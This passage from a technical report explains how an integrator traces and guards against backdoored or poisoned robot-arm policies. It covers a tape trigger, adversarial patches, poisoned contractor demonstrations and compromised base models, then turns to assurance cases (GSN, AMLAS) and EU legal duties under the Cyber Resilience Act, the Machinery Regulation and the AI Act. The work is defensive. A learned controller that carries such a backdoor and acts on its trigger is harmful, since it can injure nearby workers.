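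Tracing the cause is mostly a matter of replaying the recorded images and instruction under controlled conditions.

| Test | Result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the digest of the arm's checkpoint with the approved manifest | They differ | Updates, or storage on the arm |
| Run the approved checkpoint on the recorded inputs on another computer | It does not produce the harmful command | Middleware, or weights changed in memory |
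| Remove the tape from the recorded images | The harmful command disappears | A trigger or an adversarial patch |
| Run earlier versions of the policy | Only versions trained on the contractor's data react | Poisoned demonstrations |
| Run policies built on other base models | Only policies with this base react | The base model, or a patch that suits it |

Some policies, including π0, start each chunk from random numbers, so the arm has to log those numbers for the second test to reproduce its commands exactly. The last test is not conclusive on its own, because the patch experiments showed that sound policies differ greatly in how they react to the same pattern. Inspecting the object helps, since an ordinary roll of tape suggests a backdoor, while a strange printed pattern that resembles a robot arm suggests a patch.

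If the cause is in the demonstrations, the integrator can rank them by their influence on the harmful command, starting with the contractor's 500. It then removes the whole suspect delivery, retrains and repeats the release tests with blue tape on the bench. If the cause is the base model, every version of the policy has inherited the problem, so reverting to an earlier one won't help. The integrator could use self-distillation to suppress the known trigger for a while, or run the most important tasks with preprogrammed motions, but the fleet needs a policy built on a different base.

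## Assembling the evidence and meeting legal duties

The fleet's integrator now has thousands of records, from digests of demonstrations to measured stopping distances, but cannot tell from any one of them whether arm 137 may work beside a person. An assurance case connects the records in a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. European law requires some of these records, but it has gaps where a learned policy is hardest to check.

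### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "arm 137 may sort brackets while a person works at the next bench". The engineer breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a record to support it, and these records are the evidence. An assumption is anything the argument relies on without evidence, and a good case states every assumption so that an assessor can dispute it. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions.

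Unstated assumptions can injure people. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. Pulling over is normally the cautious response, so an engineer could easily assume it is always safe. The fleet has a similar weak point, because after a persistent alarm the arm puts its part in a reserve tray with a preprogrammed motion that is safe only if nobody has a hand in the tray.

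One case should cover both safety and security, because Feng and colleagues warn that separate assessments can overlook risks from interactions among software, sensors and actuators. For example, two separate assessments might each look complete even though the safety engineer assumes that the arm's speed limit stays at its tested value and the security engineer protects the policy but not the service through which another program can change that limit.

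### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building such a case around a machine-learned component. The method provides reusable argument patterns and a six-stage process for producing the evidence during development.

| Stage | What the fleet's integrator would show |
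|---|---|
| Scope | What the policy does, and which dangers the safety controller handles |
| Requirements | Measurable limits, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000 tasks |
| Data | Demonstrations that cover the tasks, objects and lighting on site |
| Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training settings |
| Verification | Trials on scenes that were not in the training data |
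| Deployment | Evidence that the policy still meets its requirements on the real arm |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake for cars. It reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence, and stresses that the safety case for a learned component should be developed as part of the larger system. A safety case for the fleet would therefore be incomplete if it covered the policy but not the arm, the gripper and the safety controller.

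AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The fleet's policy meets this assumption because it learns from recorded demonstrations and its weights then stay fixed, but a robot that learns while it works would not. The same paper notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. This limitation is more serious here because a backdoored policy can perform well and cope with every variation the testers try. A clean-label poisoned episode could also satisfy all four of the method's criteria for data, which are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The integrator therefore has to add claims about who recorded the data, who could have altered the weights, and what happens if a backdoor exists.

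### One branch for the fleet

The following branch supports the claim that arm 137 may sort brackets. The first two rows support the claim that the deployed policy is the approved one, and the other three support the claim that the approved policy is acceptable for this task.

| Claim | Evidence | Where evidence ends and assumption begins |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator approved this checkpoint for sorting brackets | A signed release decision that names the checkpoint's digest | Nobody has stolen the signing key |
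| Arm 137 is running that checkpoint | A fresh attestation response covering the checkpoint, action table and calibration | The security chip is sound, and nobody has changed the weights in memory since loading |
| The policy rarely moves dangerously in ordinary work | 3,000 trials of this task without a dangerous failure | Conditions on site resemble those in the trials |
| The policy has no backdoor | Review of all the contractor's episodes, training records and red-team trials | A backdoor could exist even if all these records were in order |
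| If the policy moves dangerously, the safety controller prevents injury | Measured stops at the limits on speed, force and workspace | The controller covers every dangerous movement, including a dropped part |

The trial report, the release decision and the attestation response must all include the digest of the compiled file, so that all the evidence in this branch refers to the same file.

Numbers show how much each assumption matters. Suppose the operator will accept at most one injury from a dangerous movement across the whole fleet in ten years, during which the arms would do 219 million tasks. The trials support a limit of one dangerous movement in 1,000 tasks. If a person is within reach during one task in 100, the chance that the safety controller fails to stop such a movement must be no more than

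1 / (219,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 2,190

An engineer can gather evidence about the controller, but the figure of one task in 100 is an estimate of how people behave. The multiplication also works only if dangerous movements are unrelated to whether people are nearby. An attacker can make the two coincide by showing the trigger when someone is close. If that happened once a day at each of the 200 arms, a controller that only just met the target would fail to stop a dangerous movement about once every 11 days.

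The case should therefore present "the policy has no backdoor" as an assumption with some support, and show what would happen if it were false. It should also list the events that would reopen the case, such as a new checkpoint, a different gripper or an unexplained alarm.

### Records to ask for

An assessor will find it hard to judge a finished argument alone, so it is better to ask for the underlying records and look for signs that someone produced them only to satisfy an auditor.

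| Stage | Record to ask for | Sign that it is hollow | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The collector of each episode, digests on arrival, and review results | Reviewers never rejected an episode, and nobody tested them with altered ones | Data contractor for the recordings, integrator for the review |
| Base model | The publisher's signature and account of the training | The only signature is the integrator's own, made after the download | Model publisher |
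| Fine-tuning and conversion | Signed build records from the base model to the compiled file | The last output digest differs from the file on the arm | Integrator |
| Release tests | Pass criteria dated before the trials, and results for every candidate | The report covers only the version that passed | Integrator |
| Updates | Results of attempts to install forged and old versions | The tests include only successful updates | Robot maker for firmware, integrator for the policy |
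| Middleware | Results for every permitted and forbidden connection | The forbidden messages failed, but so did the permitted ones | Integrator, with the operator for the site network |
| Safety limits | Stopping distances measured with the current gripper and load | The limits run on the same computer as the policy | Robot maker and integrator |
| Operation | Alarm counts, version reports and the results of an incident drill | The monitor has been silent for months and nobody has tested it | Operator |

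The assessor can also follow one arm's digests back to the demonstrations, which soon reveals records that exist but don't connect.

A sample of arms is less useful for checking versions. If 5 of the 200 arms run the wrong checkpoint, a random sample of ten would miss all five 77 percent of the time. Attestation is automatic, so the assessor should ask for a fresh response from every arm.

### Three European laws and their dates

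As of October 2026, three European Union laws bear on a learned robot controller, and most of their duties do not apply yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as AI for managing workers |
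| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, and the latest date for equivalent requirements on machinery |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, including robot arms and software sold for them. Springlex's copy of *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) lists the dates when the regulation takes effect.

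The reporting duties apply to manufacturers and cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies. Within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, a manufacturer must send an early warning, and within 72 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. An operator that isn't a manufacturer has no such duty, so its contract should specify whom it must tell and how quickly.

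From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, distribute updates securely, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Fixing a learned policy may be harder than legislators had in mind, because repairing a backdoored base model means training a replacement and repeating the release tests for all 13 tasks.

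### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains the most specific rules for robots. Its section on corruption requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible at all times, and collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Signed manifests, attestation and update logs would help a manufacturer show that it meets these requirements.

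These rules cover a checkpoint only if it is critical for safety. If it is, an arm that loads a substituted checkpoint without detecting the substitution would not comply. An arm that loads an approved checkpoint containing a backdoor would probably comply, because the file hasn't changed since approval.

The section on control systems is broader because it concerns results. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The section also calls for particular attention to preventing a piece held by the machine from falling. The backdoor that made industrial arms drop parts would cause this hazard. A manufacturer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable now that researchers have published it, though no court has decided the point.

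The regulation also specifies how long to keep records. Control systems must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for a year. A year of the fleet's raw recordings would take up about 1.5 pebibytes, but the safety controller's logs are much smaller.

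An authority may request source code if it needs the code to check compliance, but the regulation defines source code as human-readable software written in a programming language, which does not cover weights. An authority would learn little about how the arm behaves from code alone, so the technical documentation should include the release tests and training records.

Safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need an independent assessment, while manufacturers may assess most other robots themselves. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model with fixed weights counts. This matters little for the fleet's policy, because a separate controller without machine learning performs the safety functions, but it would matter a lot if the arms relied on a learned vision system to slow down near people.

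### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Of the three laws, only the AI Act names the main attacks on training in its binding requirements. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead a model. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training data.

These duties will reach robots indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers the Commission to make. Those rules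 must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle not need two separate conformity assessments, though the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. It also reports that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet. Until they do, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act that cover the same requirements.

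Even in 2028, the new requirements may not cover the fleet's policy. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the product also needs an independent conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The policy automates sorting, the separate controller limits the danger, and the arms probably qualify for self-assessment. On that reading, the duty to guard against poisoned data would apply to a learned model that detects people, but not to the policy that moves the arm.

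Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system outside machinery that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Those conditions include demonstrating the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a signed update would not be enough on its own. The delegated acts will determine whether robot makers can comply in the same way.

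### When the operator fine-tunes the policy

None of the fleet's five parties can supply the whole case. The robot maker knows the firmware but may never see the policy, and the model publisher doesn't know what the policy will control. An arm sold without a specific application is usually partly completed machinery under the Machinery Regulation, so its maker vouches for the arm, and whoever builds the finished system (in the fleet, the integrator) is responsible for the whole. However, a machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as complete.

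This division becomes unclear if the operator starts fine-tuning. For example, if it records 150 demonstrations of a fourteenth task and trains a new checkpoint, the integrator's test results don't cover that checkpoint, even for the original 13 tasks.

The operator becomes the legal manufacturer only if this is a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Sorting a slightly larger bracket would rarely meet this test. Handling hot castings might, if the operator had to connect a new light curtain to the safety controller. The operator would then have to assess the modified machine and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine conforms.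 Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which has its own test, a modifier becomes the manufacturer only if they also place the changed product on the market.

Fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor without making anyone the new manufacturer. The integrator could refuse responsibility for a checkpoint it didn't make, and the operator could reply that it changed only the software's training. Their contract should name one party to approve every checkpoint and require the other to supply its records. Agreeing on a change plan in advance also helps, because a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification.

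The AI Act offers a useful model for the contract. If someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and help they will provide, but this doesn't apply to free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models.

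Article 25 sets out these duties, but it is not on the list of articles that the machinery rules must reflect. The integrator should therefore write the duties into its contracts with the data contractor and the robot maker. It usually has no contract with the publisher of an open model, so it must rely on its own tests or choose another base model.

### Standards for robots and industrial systems

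Standards give manufacturers a detailed way to meet these general duties. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot and its second covers the finished application, so the robot maker and the integrator have separate requirements. The 2025 edition makes functional safety requirements more explicit, includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. Feng and colleagues place ISO 10218 in a tradition of preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. An arm that follows the standard has tested stops and limits, which partly restrict what a backdoored policy can do, but the standard provides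 no method for finding the backdoor.

The IEC 62443 series divides security duties among product suppliers, integrators and operators. Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development process, and part 4-2 covers the components. Part 4-2 requires a device to check an update's authenticity and integrity before installing it, starting at the second of four security levels. *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a commercial guide from Euronorm, refers manufacturers to part 4-2 and to EN 50742, a standard on protecting machinery against corruption, because the regulation doesn't specify how to achieve the result it requires.

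Humanoids need different rules because a two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until ISO publishes it, a manufacturer has to justify its own definition of a safe stop, and a buyer should treat any claim of compliance with a draft as provisional.

### Vehicles as a precedent

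Carmakers already work under a system for certifying updates. United Nations Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union has required both for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

An authority first audits the manufacturer's processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must be able to identify the software in each vehicle, check that an update is compatible with that vehicle, and assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before release. The vehicle must verify the update and, if installation fails, return to the previous version or a safe state.

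This arrangement would suit a robot fleet, because an authority could not examine every new checkpoint but could audit how the integrator tests and releases them. Regulation 156 also defines software as digital data and instructions, which is broad enough to include weights. A certified process can still release a poisoned policy, however. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to manage risks from its suppliers, who could include a data contractor, but it doesn't specify how to vet demonstrations.

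### Rules that reach poisoned data

| Rule | Files altered after approval | Poisoned demonstrations or base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covered | Covered only through general duties, such as care in choosing components |
| Machinery Regulation | Covered if the file is critical for safety | Not named, but the control system must withstand foreseeable attacks |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Covered | Named explicitly, but robots depend on the delegated acts |
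| ISO 10218:2025 | Covered where cybersecurity affects safety | Limits on motion may contain the effect |
| IEC 62443 | Covered | Covered only through general supplier controls |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Covered | Covered only through general management of supplier risks |

An integrator could meet the explicit requirements for machinery and still leave the contractor's 500 demonstrations unreviewed. It can close this gap now by making Article 15's list of attacks a contractual requirement, with the planted-episode test and the red-team trials as evidence. If the delegated acts later cover the policy, the integrator will already have records that would be difficult to recreate in 2028 for demonstrations recorded in 2026.
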